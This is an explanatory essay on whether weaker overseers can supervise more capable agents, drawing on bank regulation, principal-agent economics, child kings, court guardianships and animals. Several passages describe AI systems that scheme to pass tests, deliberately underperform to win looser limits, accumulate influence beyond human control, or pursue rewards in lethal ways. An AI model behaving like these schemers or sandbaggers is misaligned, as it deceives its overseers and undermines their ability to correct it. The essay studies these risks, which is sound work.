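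The Federal Reserve Board (2023) reviewed its own supervision of Silicon Valley Bank and found that its supervisors had not fully appreciated how vulnerable the bank was becoming as it grew, and that they did too little to get the weaknesses they identified fixed. They had recorded clear instances of mismanagement months before the collapse, according to American Banker's *Fed's Barr*. The Board also blamed a policy change that had weakened supervision, partly by lowering standards (bankregblog, *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*).

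Closing the expertise gap would not guarantee successful supervision, since supervision can evidently fail even when the gap is small. But a wide gap also makes losses harder to assess. These supervisors could have worked out the bank's bond losses with a calculator, while the SEC would have needed better mortgage models than Bear Stearns had.

### Slow decline and sudden collapse

Regulators' understanding of the banks declined over several years, but the damage came within days. Bear Stearns built up its mortgage holdings gradually, AIG sold most of its swaps between 2003 and 2005, and supervisors fell further behind as both businesses grew. Nobody measured this understanding directly, so it is impossible to say how steadily it declined.

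Borrowing explains much of the difference, because it can turn a small, steady measurement error into a sudden collapse. A bank might have $100 billion of assets and $3 billion of capital, with models that overstate the value of those assets by another $500 million every three months. After a year and a half, it would still report $3 billion of capital but actually have none. If it relies on money that lenders can withdraw overnight, it can fail as soon as they suspect this, because each lender has a reason to withdraw before the others do.

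Silicon Valley Bank also collapsed suddenly, although its risk was easy to understand. Such collapses are therefore sudden at least partly because of how banks finance themselves, and we should not assume that every widening expertise gap ends in sudden collapse. Understanding a bank's risks can give regulators early warning. The official capital ratio gave no warning at Bear Stearns, where it still looked adequate in the week the bank failed.

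### Rules that require less understanding

After the crisis, some regulators argued for checks that would work even if they could not follow the banks' models. In the speech *The dog and the frisbee*, Bank of England officials Haldane and Madouros (2012) pointed out that a dog can catch a frisbee by following a simple rule, even though the physics of its flight is complicated. They complained about the "Tower of Basel", their nickname for the ever more complicated regulations that regulators had written in response to a complicated financial system.

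The best-known simple rule is the leverage ratio, which compares a bank's capital with its total assets and ignores how risky the bank says they are. If the bank in the earlier table also had to hold capital equal to at least 5 per cent of its assets, it would need at least $5 billion in every row, whatever risk its models estimated. *Model-Based Capital Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2025), a review of the research, favours simple rules of this kind together with strong capital requirements.

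A leverage ratio treats a government bond and a subprime mortgage alike, so if regulators use it alone, a bank can take more risk without needing more capital. Basel III, the international agreement that followed the crisis, therefore uses both kinds of rule. Its minimum leverage ratio is only 3 per cent, which seems to allow about $33 of assets for each dollar of capital, the same as Bear Stearns had. The two figures are not fully comparable, because Basel III counts some risks that do not appear among a bank's ordinary assets.

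Someone also has to value the assets correctly. The inspector general's expert noted that banks in trouble have an incentive to delay recording losses, which would force them to raise expensive new capital. Silicon Valley Bank could do this without breaking a rule, because accounting standards let it record most of its bonds at roughly what it had paid for them. Its capital looked healthy until it needed to sell them.

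Regulators also make more use of stress tests, which estimate what would happen to a bank in a severe recession or other disaster. For the largest American banks, the Federal Reserve now chooses the scenario and runs its own models, so it depends less on the banks' judgement than the International Monetary Fund did in 2007. But it still has to choose a scenario that would expose the banks' weaknesses. A month before rising interest rates caused Silicon Valley Bank to fail, the Federal Reserve published its main scenario for that year's tests, in which rates fell. The bank did not have to take that test, and passing it would have revealed little about its main weakness.

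These rules have not yet faced a crisis on the scale of 2008, so there is little evidence of how well they work. They are also easy to weaken. American regulators had relaxed the capital and cash requirements for banks of Silicon Valley Bank's size, and the Federal Reserve later concluded that stricter requirements might not have saved the bank but would probably have made it more resilient, according to Reg Report's *Bank's board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB* (2023).

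A comparable rule for an AI system might limit how much money or equipment it controls, whatever reasons it gives for needing more. The overseer would not need to understand those reasons, but would need to know about everything that should count towards the limit. Before 2008, banks exploited gaps in regulators' knowledge by keeping debts in derivatives and in separate entities that did not appear in their main accounts. In early 2006, SEC staff believed that Bear Stearns was still adjusting its balance sheet at the end of each quarter, which would have made its reported borrowing lower than its usual level.

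## Does economic theory predict that a cleverer agent is harder to supervise?

Economic theory predicts that a cleverer agent is harder to supervise if its cleverness helps it make bad work look good or lets it do harmful things that nobody thought to forbid, but not because of cleverness alone. Most of the economic models leave out both of these abilities, so they are less reassuring about superhuman AI than they first appear.

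### Hanson's challenge to Christiano

Christiano expects machine learning to make society much better at pursuing whatever is easy to measure, such as profits or fewer complaints about crime. It would help less with what people actually want, such as useful products and real safety. Some AI systems would also come to seek influence for its own sake, until people could no longer regain control.

In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, Hanson reads the claim that a cleverer agent is harder to supervise as a prediction of enormous agency rents and losses. He expects these to grow only in step with the value of the work, which would leave the principal better off, and he knew of no agency research that supported anything worse. Economists usually assume that agents are perfectly rational, which he takes to mean infinitely clever, yet their models still tend to produce modest rents.

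Hanson also lists what does make agents harder to supervise. Some items fit superhuman AI well, such as actions hidden from the principal and from other agents, and agents that can easily coordinate. Another item, the agent being unique, is more encouraging because software is easy to copy.

The argument from rationality is weaker than it looks, because a perfectly rational agent only chooses the best of the options the economist has written into the model. If a model only lets a surgeon operate carefully or carelessly, even an infinitely clever surgeon can't forge a scan. These models therefore show what happens when an agent reasons perfectly about a few options, but a cleverer agent in real life may have more options to choose from.

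### A bonus for a good report

A textbook example shows how an agent's cleverness could matter. An owner hires an agent but cannot see how hard it works. Honest work costs the agent 10 and earns a good report from an inspector 90 per cent of the time. Shirking costs nothing and earns a good report with probability p. The owner pays a bonus for a good report and nothing otherwise. According to *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (2026), the best contract for an agent with only two actions pays for a single outcome, the one that best distinguishes the action the owner wants from the other.

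Honest work raises the agent's chance of the bonus by 0.9 − p. The agent will do it only if that extra chance is worth at least 10, the cost of the work, so the bonus must be at least 10/(0.9 − p). An honest agent collects the bonus 90 per cent of the time. If the owner pays the smallest bonus that works, the agent's rent, which is its expected bonus minus the cost of the work, is 10p/(0.9 − p). The table assumes that honest work is worth 50 to the owner.

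| Chance that shirking earns a good report (p) | Bonus needed | Average payment | Agent's rent | Owner's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 11.1 | 10 | 0 | 40 |
| 50% | 25 | 22.5 | 12.5 | 27.5 |
| 60% | 33.3 | 30 | 20 | 20 |
| 70% | 50 | 45 | 35 | 5 |
| 72% | 55.6 | 50 | 40 | 0 |
| 80% | 100 | 90 | 80 | −40 |

As p rises, the rent grows smoothly but at an increasing rate, and the owner's gain shrinks accordingly. Once p passes 72 per cent, the owner is better off not hiring the agent. At 90 per cent, no bonus can induce honest work, because an agent who shirks gets a good report as often as one who works.

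If p stays the same, Hanson is right. Doubling both the cost and the value of the work doubles the rent and the owner's gain, however clever the agent is. Cleverness can even help the owner. If a more skilled agent raises p from 50 to 70 per cent but cuts the cost of honest work from 10 to 3, its rent falls from 12.5 to 10.5 and the owner's gain rises from 27.5 to 36.5. The danger is an agent that improves faster at fooling the inspector than at doing the work.

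Rents arise here because the owner can't fine the agent. *Endogenous agency problems and the dynamics of rents* (Biais and Landier, 2018) traces them to the same two causes, hidden effort and an agent who has nothing to forfeit. If the agent could put down a deposit of 40 and lose it after a bad report, the contract would be worth signing until p reached 80 per cent instead of 72.

An AI system may be cheaper to motivate. Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, note that the rewards used to steer an AI need not cost money and can be as large as the designer likes. The owner would then pay only the 10 that the work costs, and would keep the full gain of 40 until p reached 90 per cent. Above 90 per cent, the reward would encourage shirking, and a larger reward would only encourage it more. This remedy would therefore work up to a higher p if rewards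 were free, but it would fail more abruptly after that.

### Agents who make their own work hard to check

An agent may also be able to choose how complicated its work is. In Biais and Landier's model, fund managers choose their skills early in their careers. More complex methods earn higher returns but take more effort to apply properly, so investors have to pay managers more to keep them from shirking. For example, an investment might return 2 in total with simple methods, 3.5 with fairly complex ones and 3.92 with very complex ones. If this extra pay is calculated as in the model, ignoring interest, the manager receives 0, 0.88 and 1.57 respectively, which leaves the investor with 2, 2.62 and 2.35. Both sides gain from some complexity, but managers prefer more of it than investors do.

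Competition from older managers with simpler methods only partly limits this growth in complexity. Investors can motivate young managers cheaply by promising to pay them later, which doesn't work with someone about to retire. Each generation can therefore choose slightly more complex methods than the last and still be hired. Biais and Landier also found that pay at American firms grew more between 2010 and 2016 in industries where complexity had increased more, though they do not claim that one caused the other.

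*Bounded Rationality, Complexity, and Agency Rents* (2025) models cleverness directly, using experts and novices who can each handle only so much complexity. More complex work earns them higher rents, so they push for the most complex work they can manage, and their mental limits help restrain them. An AI system with much higher limits would lack that restraint, although this matters only if the AI gains something from rents.

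### Harmful actions that the principal never thought of

Carlier and Davidson, who examined Hanson's argument in 2020, found a more basic gap in the research. Most models assume that the principal knows everything the agent could do. But many people who worry about AI accidents fear that an AI will achieve its goal in a disastrous way nobody had considered.

The economist Daniel Garrett was asked about a hypothetical AI that controls the climate. Suppose someone rewards it for reducing carbon dioxide, believing it can do so only by capturing and storing the gas. The AI also knows of a chemical reaction that would reduce carbon dioxide but indirectly kill everyone. Garrett replied that the reward could then encourage the AI to kill everyone. He suggested that economists may have paid little attention to such cases because the conclusion follows so directly from the assumptions, and he warned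 against taking this lack of attention as evidence that such cases can't happen.

Carlier and Davidson doubted that better models would help much, because the main uncertainty is whether the principal has overlooked something, and anyone building a model has to assume an answer to that. They searched for models in which the principal reasons less well than the agent, and asked several specialists, but found only two such models.

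Hanson replied that people already often fail to foresee what their agents might do, so economists would have had good reason to add such ignorance to their models if models without it explained real agency problems badly. He thought anyone who believes AI is different should build a model that shows it. He added that critics can accuse any theory of resting on doubtful assumptions. He also said he had never called the research strong evidence against Christiano, only that the burden of argument lay with those who think AI is a special case.

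Hanson also said that in existing models with a less rational principal and a perfectly rational agent, the agent does not earn huge extra rents. When another commenter asked for examples, he linked to three papers. The commenter replied that in all three the principal was at least as rational as the agent. Unless better examples turn up, Hanson's reassurance about unequal intelligence is based mainly on models that do not include it.

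Economists have made some progress on the case where a principal knows only some of the agent's possible actions. *Repeated Contracting with Multiple Non-Myopic Agents* (2024) cites a 2015 result by Gabriel Carroll that, in this case, the contract with the best guaranteed result for the principal pays the agent a fixed share of what it produces.

Suppose the owner knows one method, which produces 50 and costs the agent 10, and offers the agent half of the output. The agent can earn 15 with that method (half of 50, minus 10). It will switch to a method the owner doesn't know about only if it can earn at least 15 that way, which requires an output of at least 30. The owner's half is then at least 15 too, whatever the method is.

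This guarantee holds however clever the agent is, as long as the output includes everything the owner cares about and the agent cannot fake it. In the climate example, the reward depended on carbon dioxide but not on human survival. The guarantee also fails if the agent shares in profits but not in losses, because it may then prefer a method that usually earns a little more but occasionally destroys everything.

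An agent might also deliberately hide its abilities. *Strategic Disclosure of Action Space in Principal-Agent Contracts* (2026) models an agent that decides which of its possible actions to reveal before the principal writes the contract.

### Betrayal and the growth of influence

The AI researcher Stuart Armstrong objected that Hanson had looked only at economics, where courts and rivals usually punish agents who abuse their position. In politics, advisers have deposed and killed the rulers they served, including child monarchs. Armstrong concluded that Hanson's argument depends entirely on whether institutions or rivals can stop powerful AI systems from abusing their position.

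Carlier and Davidson agreed that most models assume enforceable contracts, but they thought this assumption was reasonable while AI systems are about as clever as people, or if other powerful AI systems enforce the contracts. They added that people would stop using AI systems if they couldn't enforce contracts with them. That is true only if people notice the problem in time and can still stop.

Christiano himself answered that the scenario doesn't require unusually large rents. Ordinary rents would slowly make AI systems richer and more influential, and people could lose out later, in a conflict or a race for resources. The bonus example shows how this might happen. At p = 50 per cent, each job gives the owner 27.5 and the agent 12.5. Suppose people start with 100 and AI systems with nothing, and both save everything they earn. After 20 jobs, people have 650 and AI systems have 250. People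 are more than six times richer than they were, but AI systems own 28 per cent of the total.

Agency models measure the size of agents' rents, but not what agents later do with them. Hanson's argument therefore doesn't address Christiano's main fear, although Carlier and Davidson admitted that Hanson's reading of the original essay was reasonable. Christiano's fear also needs support from outside the theory, because an AI can't save anything if its owner switches it off after each job, competition among copies may drive rents down, and the owner may keep whatever is left.

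### Whether AI systems respond to incentives

All of this assumes an agent that wants something and responds to rewards. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that an AI agent has no interests of its own, so incentive pay can't motivate it. It can still act against the principal's wishes, partly because nobody can write down the principal's goals completely. Hadfield and Koh's *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) compares this problem to an incomplete contract between people. They suggest that developers might build AI agents that never shirk, which would make some supervision unnecessary. But they warn against just relabelling the people in existing economic models as AI, because developers can't be sure what goal an AI is pursuing.

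Bergemann and colleagues reply that incentives can be useful even if an AI doesn't literally want anything, as long as its choices are consistent enough to look as though it does. Whether they are consistent enough has to be tested case by case. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) similarly argues that a contract is an incentive only if the AI's behaviour can change in response to it, and proposes measuring how much it changes. In Erlei's experiment, a language model had no reason to cheat because the markups were equal, but it still gave every client the minor treatment. A contract that would work on a rational agent may therefore fail on a real AI system.

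Where AI agents do respond to pay, they may do so abruptly. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) studies an agent that secretly chooses which AI model to use for a job, and finds a level of pay at which the agent switches from one model to another. Suppose a successful job is worth 50. A cheap model costs the agent 1 and succeeds 60 per cent of the time, while a better one costs 5 and succeeds 90 per cent of the time. An agent paid 27 per cent of the value will always use the better model, but at 26 per cent it will always use the cheap one.

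Kolt is more doubtful about incentives, monitoring and enforcement in general, and argues that they may not work on AI agents that act at great speed and scale and make decisions people can't interpret.

### How much to delegate

Herrmann, Chari and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, ask how closely an agent's goals must match the principal's before delegation makes sense. The answer depends on how much the principal delegates. A principal willing to delegate any decision at all needs an agent whose values match their own almost perfectly, however intelligent the agent is. If the two would rank even one pair of options differently, the next decision could be between those two options, and the principal would regret delegating it.

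Narrower delegation can work despite much more disagreement. In a simplified version of one of their examples, a box is equally likely to contain a loss of $400 or a gain of $25, $100 or $225. Opening it loses Alice $12.50 on average, so on her own she leaves it shut. Bob can rule out one of the wrong amounts before deciding, but he weighs gains and losses by their square roots. He opens the box if he has ruled out the $400 loss, which is right for Alice, but also if he has ruled out the $25 gain, which loses her $25 on average. Overall, his choices earn her about $23 a box. An equally informed agent with her own values would earn her $29, but she still does much better with Bob than by leaving every box shut.

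A more capable agent also has more options and faces different decisions. Herrmann and colleagues call this its reach, and show that greater reach can make delegation either much better or much worse. So an owner who knows an AI is safe for one kind of decision can't assume it will stay safe as its reach grows.

Another approach is to limit how many decisions an untrusted AI can affect. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) describes a risky treatment that helps 40 patients in 100 and harms the rest. An AI sees a trait that divides the patients into groups of 40 and 60, and reports how many in each group need treatment. If the smaller group is exactly the 40 who need it and the AI is honest, all 40 get it. A hostile AI can instead claim that 40 of the 60 in the larger group need treatment and that nobody in the smaller group does. That matches the known total of 40, so the doctors don't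 detect the lie, and they treat 60 people who don't need it.

The safeguard is to give the AI only information that singles out a small group. If 25 patients in 100 need treatment and the AI can distinguish only one in 100 from the rest, it can cause at most one needless treatment. This limit holds even for an AI that knows everything, but it also means an honest AI can help only one patient in 100, so doctors who want more of the benefit have to accept more of the risk.

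Such a limit is harder to set when the owner doesn't know how capable the AI is. Bergemann and colleagues assume that an AI can hide its abilities in a test but can't fake abilities it lacks. Suppose an AI buys supplies for jobs that need anything from $0 to $100 and always wants to overspend by a fixed amount. In their model, the best spending limit is either $100 minus the fixed amount or the most the AI can handle, whichever is lower.

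| | Less able AI (handles up to $80) | More able AI (handles up to $100) | Result of testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability reduces bias | Overspends by $40, best limit $60 | Overspends by $10, best limit $90 | Each AI gets its best limit |
| Ability increases bias | Overspends by $10, best limit $80 | Overspends by $40, best limit $60 | The more able AI does badly on purpose to get the $80 limit |

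In the bottom row, testing doesn't help the owner. If the two kinds of AI are equally likely, the owner's best option is to set a single limit of about $71 for both. So whether cleverer agents are harder to supervise depends on whether their goals move closer to the owner's or further away, which the theory can't determine.

The same paper contains the most encouraging result for weak overseers. Suppose the AI wants to overspend by $30, and its monitor has no idea how much any job needs. The best spending limit would cut the owner's loss by 40 per cent. But if the monitor can reward and penalise the AI, it can penalise each dollar spent by just enough to cancel the AI's bias. The AI will then spend the right amount on every job, even though the monitor never learns what that amount is.

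The monitor can therefore know far less than the AI about the work, but it must know how biased the AI is. If the monitor believes the bias is $30 when it is $50, the AI will still overspend by $20.

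## Have children, wards or animals ever supervised more capable adults?

Children, wards and animals have hardly ever supervised the more capable people around them. Many fared well anyway, usually because other capable adults were watching or because the stronger party cared about them.

### An eight-year-old who must hire a chief executive

The monitor in Bergemann and colleagues' model knows how biased the AI is. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, in *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning*, imagines an overseer who lacks that knowledge. An eight-year-old has inherited a $1 trillion company and has no trusted adult to turn to. The child must hire an adult to run the company, invest the fortune and make a parent's decisions, such as choosing a school. The applicants come without CVs or references, so the child has to devise an interview or trial to choose between them.

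Cotra sorts the applicants by motive. Saints want to look after the child's long-term interests. Sycophants want to please the child now, or to satisfy the letter of the child's instructions, whatever happens later. Schemers want the company for their own purposes. The table shows how sycophants and schemers could pass each test the child might think of.

| The child's test | How a Sycophant passes | How a Schemer passes |
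|---|---|---|
| Ask for a plan, and choose the one that makes most sense | Offers a bad plan that sounds good to a child, then faithfully carries it out | Says whatever will win the job |
| Show how you would decide, and choose whoever decides most like you | Runs the company as an eight-year-old would | Copies the child until hired |
| Let each applicant take charge for a while, and choose whoever gets the best results | Keeps the child happy at the expense of later years | Does good work until the job is secure |

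The tests exclude some people, such as an applicant who loses money during the trial. But they select for the ability to impress an eight-year-old, which a competent applicant of any kind will have. A longer trial would expose a Sycophant whose choices turned out badly before it ended, but not a Schemer, who can wait until it is over.

If the tests can't separate the three kinds, the child's chance of hiring a Saint is the share of Saints among those who pass. In Cotra's analogy, the child stands for the people who train an AI, and the hiring process stands for training, which searches for a model that performs well. Optimists expect this search to find something like a Saint most easily, while pessimists expect a Schemer. The thought experiment shows that good performance in the tests is weak evidence either way, but it can't settle which of them is right.

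Cotra also removes most of the protections a real heir would have, including references and trustworthy adults. Real children have inherited kingdoms with some of these protections, and historians know what happened to many of those children.

### Children on the throne

Hanson used a similar example to support the opposite conclusion in his dispute with Christiano over agency rents. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, he imagines a rich twelve-year-old, perhaps a king or queen, who needs agents to manage a fortune or a kingdom. He thinks it far from obvious that the child would be worse off with a cleverer agent, or if all the available agents became cleverer, and suspects the child would be better off.

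Armstrong answered with examples of real child rulers whose agents had betrayed them. Edward V of England was 12 when he inherited the throne in 1483. His uncle Richard, who was supposed to protect him, took the crown within three months, and Edward was probably murdered soon afterwards. Athitayawong, who ruled the kingdom of Ayutthaya in what is now Thailand, was about ten when his chief administrator deposed him in 1629, 36 days into his reign. The Guangxu Emperor of China inherited the throne at three, and the Empress Dowager Cixi, his former regent, put him under house arrest in 1898. He was 27 by then, so his case mainly shows that a regent's power can outlast the ruler's childhood.

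If agents become more dangerous as the gap in ability between them and their ruler widens, child rulers should lose their thrones more often than adult rulers. Examples of deposed children are weak evidence of this, because advisers and generals have overthrown many adults too.

The best data come from *Delivering Stability* (Kokkonen and Sundell, 2014), which traced the fates of 961 monarchs in 42 European states between 1000 and 1800. It counted a monarch as deposed if domestic opponents murdered him or forced him to abdicate, or if he died in a civil war.

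| Who inherits | Monarchs | Average age at accession | Share deposed | Average reign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The eldest son (primogeniture) | 451 | 26 | 16% | 21.6 years |
| Whoever the elite elects | 386 | 30 | 49% | 12.4 years |
| The next brother (agnatic seniority) | 124 | 35 | 57% | 9.1 years |

The article gives no separate deposition rate for monarchs who inherited as children, which is the figure needed to judge Hanson and Armstrong's disagreement. The closest result is Kokkonen and Sundell's estimate that each extra year of age at accession raised the risk of deposition by about 2 per cent, after allowing for the succession rule and other differences between states. If that held down to childhood, a king who inherited at ten would have faced about a third less risk at each point in his reign than one who inherited at 30.

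That is mildly encouraging for Hanson, but the estimate assumes that each year of age has the same effect, so it could miss a danger that affected only children. The effect was also too small to distinguish from chance when the researchers used an older, narrower list of depositions. The researchers suggest that a young monarch could win the elite's loyalty because he had many years ahead to reward them. If so, the protection that youth gave kings had nothing to do with how well they could judge their ministers.

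Counting depositions also misses some failures. The researchers treat a regent as the child's servant, so a boy who kept his crown while his regent plundered the treasury counts as a survivor. The count also omits children whose relatives killed them before they could inherit. After the Frankish king Chlodomer died in 524, for example, his brothers murdered two of his young sons to stop them claiming a share of power. History Today's *Minor Monarchs* reports that such killings were less of a danger in many kingdoms by the eleventh century.

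### What protected boy kings

Between 500 and 1500, nearly 100 rulers in Europe and Byzantium inherited the throne before the age of 15, according to History Today. Most of what protected these children required no judgement from them.

Under primogeniture, everyone could work out who the next king would be. Kokkonen and Sundell argue in *How Medieval and Early Modern Monarchies Cheated Death* that this let nobles unite around a known heir instead of fighting over the throne. The rule was bad at finding talented rulers, but they think uncertainty about the succession did more harm than incompetence. Kings reinforced the rule by collecting promises of support for their heirs. In 1212 the king of Scots swore to support the future Henry III of England, who was then four.

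Rival adults also protected the child by restraining one another. *Child Kingship in England, Scotland, France, and Germany, c.1050 – c.1250* (Ward, 2017) studies seven boys who became kings. Only two faced a serious and sustained attempt to put someone else on the throne, and both quarrels began before the child's reign. Henry III inherited at nine, during a civil war against his father. Malcolm IV of Scotland inherited at 12 and had to fight relatives who believed the crown was rightfully theirs.

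Ambitious men usually tried to control a boy king, because whoever controlled him could govern in his name. Groups of nobles kidnapped Henry IV of Germany and Alexander III of Scotland, but Ward points out that they wanted to become the boys' guardians and advisers. They did not demand a ransom or dispute the boys' right to rule.

For the same reason, nobles kept a close watch on whoever held the position. Supporters of the Earl of Chester complained to the Pope that Henry III's guardian, William Marshal, was too old for the task. German bishops withheld their customary services from Henry IV because they believed one adviser, Adalbert, was keeping the others away from him. When Marshal was dying, he entrusted Henry III to the Pope and the Pope's representative because he feared the English barons would fight over the guardianship.

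This scrutiny was a poor guide to a guardian's performance, because rivals had a strong motive to find fault but not to be fair. Henry IV's mother, Agnes of Poitou, relied heavily on one bishop's advice, and a rumour spread that they were lovers. Ward attributes such stories largely to men who resented their loss of influence, and finds that the attacks on queen mothers had little to do with how well they ruled.

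Nobles could also take advantage of a child king themselves. Philip I of France inherited the throne as a small boy in 1060. A document issued in his name late that year or in 1061 said that many nobles were pressing him with demands, all of which they considered just, and that nobody was certain which ones really were. Philip needed an adult on his side who could judge the demands. When French barons later asked Louis IX's mother, Blanche of Castile, for large estates, she refused.

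Historians disagree about how much harm child kingship did. Jørgen Møller writes in *The perennial problem of succession* (OUPblog, 2022) that the reigns of underage kings "almost invariably created political instability". Henry III's guardians had to fight off a French prince and repeatedly reconfirm Magna Carta, which limited the king's power. Ward replies that nobles also pressed their claims by force when adult kings began their reigns. Both agree that boys could keep their crowns despite the unrest. On this evidence, a child king was likely to lose land and authority to his more capable subjects, but much less likely to lose the throne.

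In Edward V's case, the protection failed quickly. Before Richard took the crown, he arrested the maternal uncle who had been raising Edward and had Lord Hastings, another of Edward's supporters, executed. That left nobody close to the king who was strong enough to stop him. Richard was also a dangerous choice of guardian because he was close in line to the throne himself. Kokkonen and Sundell found that monarchs succeeded by brothers were four to six times as likely to have lost their thrones by force as monarchs succeeded by sons. The comparison exaggerates the danger, since a brother who seizes the throne becomes the successor by doing so. But a child king has no sons, so the next in line is often a brother or an uncle.

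A boy king would also grow up, which gave his guardian a reason to be careful. The guardian of a ten-year-old knew that within a decade the king might examine the accounts and punish any theft. An AI system that was already more capable than its overseers, and still improving, would not have that reason to be careful.

### Adults under guardianship

Many adults who need a guardian will never be able to hold that guardian accountable. American courts appoint guardians for people who can't manage their own affairs, called wards, such as someone with advanced dementia. The guardian may control the ward's money, medical care or both, and the ward typically loses the right to sign contracts, sell property and make medical decisions. A ward can't leave or refuse to pay as an unhappy client could, so the law makes a court responsible for checking the guardian.

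The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, has looked at how well courts do this. GAO's *Guardianships* (2010) examined 20 cases in which the authorities had already found a guardian guilty or liable. The guardians had improperly taken $5.4 million from 158 people. One of them, a former taxi driver in Missouri, embezzled more than $640,000 from an 87-year-old man with Alzheimer's disease and spent some of it on a Hummer. County workers found the man living in the guardian's filthy basement.

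In six of the 20 cases, courts had failed to screen the guardian adequately, and in 12 they had failed to oversee the guardian after the appointment. Investigators also tested the screening by applying for certification in four states as two invented applicants, one with bad credit and one with a dead person's Social Security number. They met the requirements in all four states, and nobody checked the applicants' credit or whether the number was valid.

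These results show that courts can miss crude fraud, but not how often they do. The investigators chose cases that had gone wrong and states that required neither fingerprint checks nor lengthy training. They also found hundreds of allegations from 45 states and Washington, DC, but could not determine whether abuse was widespread. Six years later, GAO's *Elder Abuse* (2016) reported that the extent of abuse was still unknown. Court officials in the six states GAO consulted could not provide reliable figures.

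The most thorough review since then is *Summary of the Environmental Scan of Guardianship Abuse and Fraud* (Teaster, Wood and colleagues, 2023), which the Justice Department funded. Its best estimate is that about 1.3 million adult guardianship cases in America are subject to court review, a figure based on inconsistent reports from selected states. None of the state experts consulted could provide the rate of confirmed abuse. A rate of 1 per cent would mean 13,000 cases of abuse and a rate of 10 per cent would mean 130,000, and it's impossible to tell from existing records which is closer to the truth.

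Teaster and colleagues found that courts learn about abuse in four main ways, and each of them has gaps.

| Source of information | Why it may fail |
|---|---|
| The guardian's own reports and accounts | The guardian may not file them, and the court may not fully review them |
| Complaints | Most states have no formal procedure, and courts' responses vary widely |
| Adult Protective Services, the state agencies that investigate abuse | Agencies in some states do not regularly pass allegations to the court |
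| Visitors who check on the ward for the court | Most states and localities have no such programme |

A complaint is the only check on a guardian that the ward can start, and the ward may be too ill to notice the abuse or may depend on the guardian to make a phone call. A court that relies on the guardian's own accounts is in a similar position to the regulators who relied on banks' own models, although the accounts are much easier to understand.

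The expertise gap between guardian and judge is small. A judge doesn't need special training to see that a ward with dementia had no use for a Hummer. GAO describes state and local efforts to look for such warning signs, including unusually high fees and excessive spending on vehicles and restaurants. The courts' main problem is a lack of time, staff and usable records. In most states, the judges who handle guardianship also hear criminal trials, divorces and traffic cases. Courts must keep overseeing a guardian after appointing one, whereas most other cases end with the judge's decision. Some judges also have an incentive to close cases quickly, because it makes them look efficient.

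There is weak evidence that court supervision does some good. Teaster and colleagues reviewed press reports and found that guardians were responsible for financial exploitation less often than relatives and carers who were not guardians. Exploitation also involved the misuse of guardianship less often than the misuse of powers of attorney, which let one person act for another without a court appointing anyone. But journalists don't report a representative sample of cases, and far more people may have such informal arrangements than have guardians.

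### A mother and her baby

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, thinks the only model we have of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one is "a mother being controlled by her baby". *'Godfather of AI' says tech companies should imbue AI models with 'maternal instincts'* (Rogelberg, 2025) reports that Hinton told a conference in Las Vegas that intelligent AI systems would quickly develop the goals of staying alive and gaining more control. He argued that developers should therefore give them something like a maternal instinct instead of trying to dominate them. Most systems with this instinct would not want to get rid of it, he said, because they would not want people to die.

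A baby can influence when its mother pays attention to it, even at three in the morning, but it can't supervise her. To do that, it would have to judge what she does and correct her when she is wrong, and it can't tell whether she has measured the medicine correctly. The mother decides what is good for the baby. It may scream at a vaccination that it needs, and a good mother will go ahead anyway. People whom an AI looked after in this way would not be in charge, though they might be safe and comfortable.

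Evolution had also shaped mothers' feelings long before the baby was born, so the baby doesn't have to create those feelings or test whether they are genuine, whereas AI developers would have to do both. Cotra uses evolution to explain why creating them could go wrong. Evolution favoured people who had many surviving children, but it produced people who also care about friendship and careers, and who mostly don't try to have as many children as they can. Training that rewards an AI for caring behaviour might similarly leave it with some other goal that happened to produce that behaviour during training. An AI that behaved like a devoted mother could therefore still be one of Cotra's Sycophants or Schemers.

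Hinton's word "most" also matters. If nearly all mothers are devoted, nearly all babies are safe, because each mother has power over only a few children. But a single powerful enough AI system without the instinct could harm far more people.

One can also dispute that mothers and babies are the only example. Kings have often commanded ministers cleverer than themselves, and boy kings are an extreme case. Hinton could answer that such a king didn't control his ministers alone. A minister who disobeyed had to fear soldiers, judges and rival ministers, who were about as clever as he was. Most mothers, by contrast, would look after their babies even if nobody was watching.

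That answer makes the example more distinctive, but it also shows that the baby's care depends mostly on the mother's motives and little on the baby's control over her. Even so, societies do not rely on those motives alone. Relatives, doctors and social workers look out for neglect, and a court can take a child away from a dangerous parent.

### Pets, livestock and honeyguides

The gap between animals and people is even wider. A dog can whine at the door until its owner opens it, and an attentive owner learns to recognise when it is hungry, frightened or in pain. These signals show what the dog wants at that moment, which helps an owner who already wants to treat it well but does little to restrain one who doesn't. The dog can't judge whether its owner chose a good vet, and it has no say in whether the vet puts it down.

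Farm animals depend more on the farmer's interests than on affection. A sick cow gives less milk, so even an unsentimental farmer has a reason to treat her. That reason disappears when her milk no longer pays for her feed, and the farmer may then send her to slaughter. Some suffering doesn't reduce output enough to matter to the farmer. Hens can lay plenty of eggs in cages too small for them to spread their wings. The European Union has banned the barest of these cages only because some people objected to how others were treating hens.

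Honeyguides have more bargaining power. These small African birds lead honey hunters to wild bees' nests. The hunters subdue the bees with smoke, take the honey and leave the wax, which the bird eats. A honeyguide has information the hunters want and can notice whether it has been fed, so it is closer than a dog or a cow to an employer who pays for results.

Honeyguides lead people to bees' nests and eat the comb left behind, but people can outwit them. Anthropologists have seen Hadza hunters in Tanzania bury, burn or hide the leftover comb, which keeps the bird hungry and ready to lead them to another nest. The bird also has less influence over hunters who can easily buy sugar or keep their own hives, because they have less reason to follow it. People might have similar influence over a more capable AI while it needed their knowledge, labour or permission, but they would lose it if the AI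 could get these elsewhere or do without them.

### Who restrains the stronger party

The table compares what the weaker party can do in each case with what mainly restrains the stronger one.

| Weaker party | What it can do | What mainly restrains the stronger party |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's eight-year-old | Set tests that a Schemer can pass | The applicant's own motives |
| Boy king | Little, until he grows up | Rival nobles, relatives and succession rules |
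| Ward | Complain, if well enough | A court |
| Baby | Cry | The mother's own motives, with relatives and courts as a backstop |
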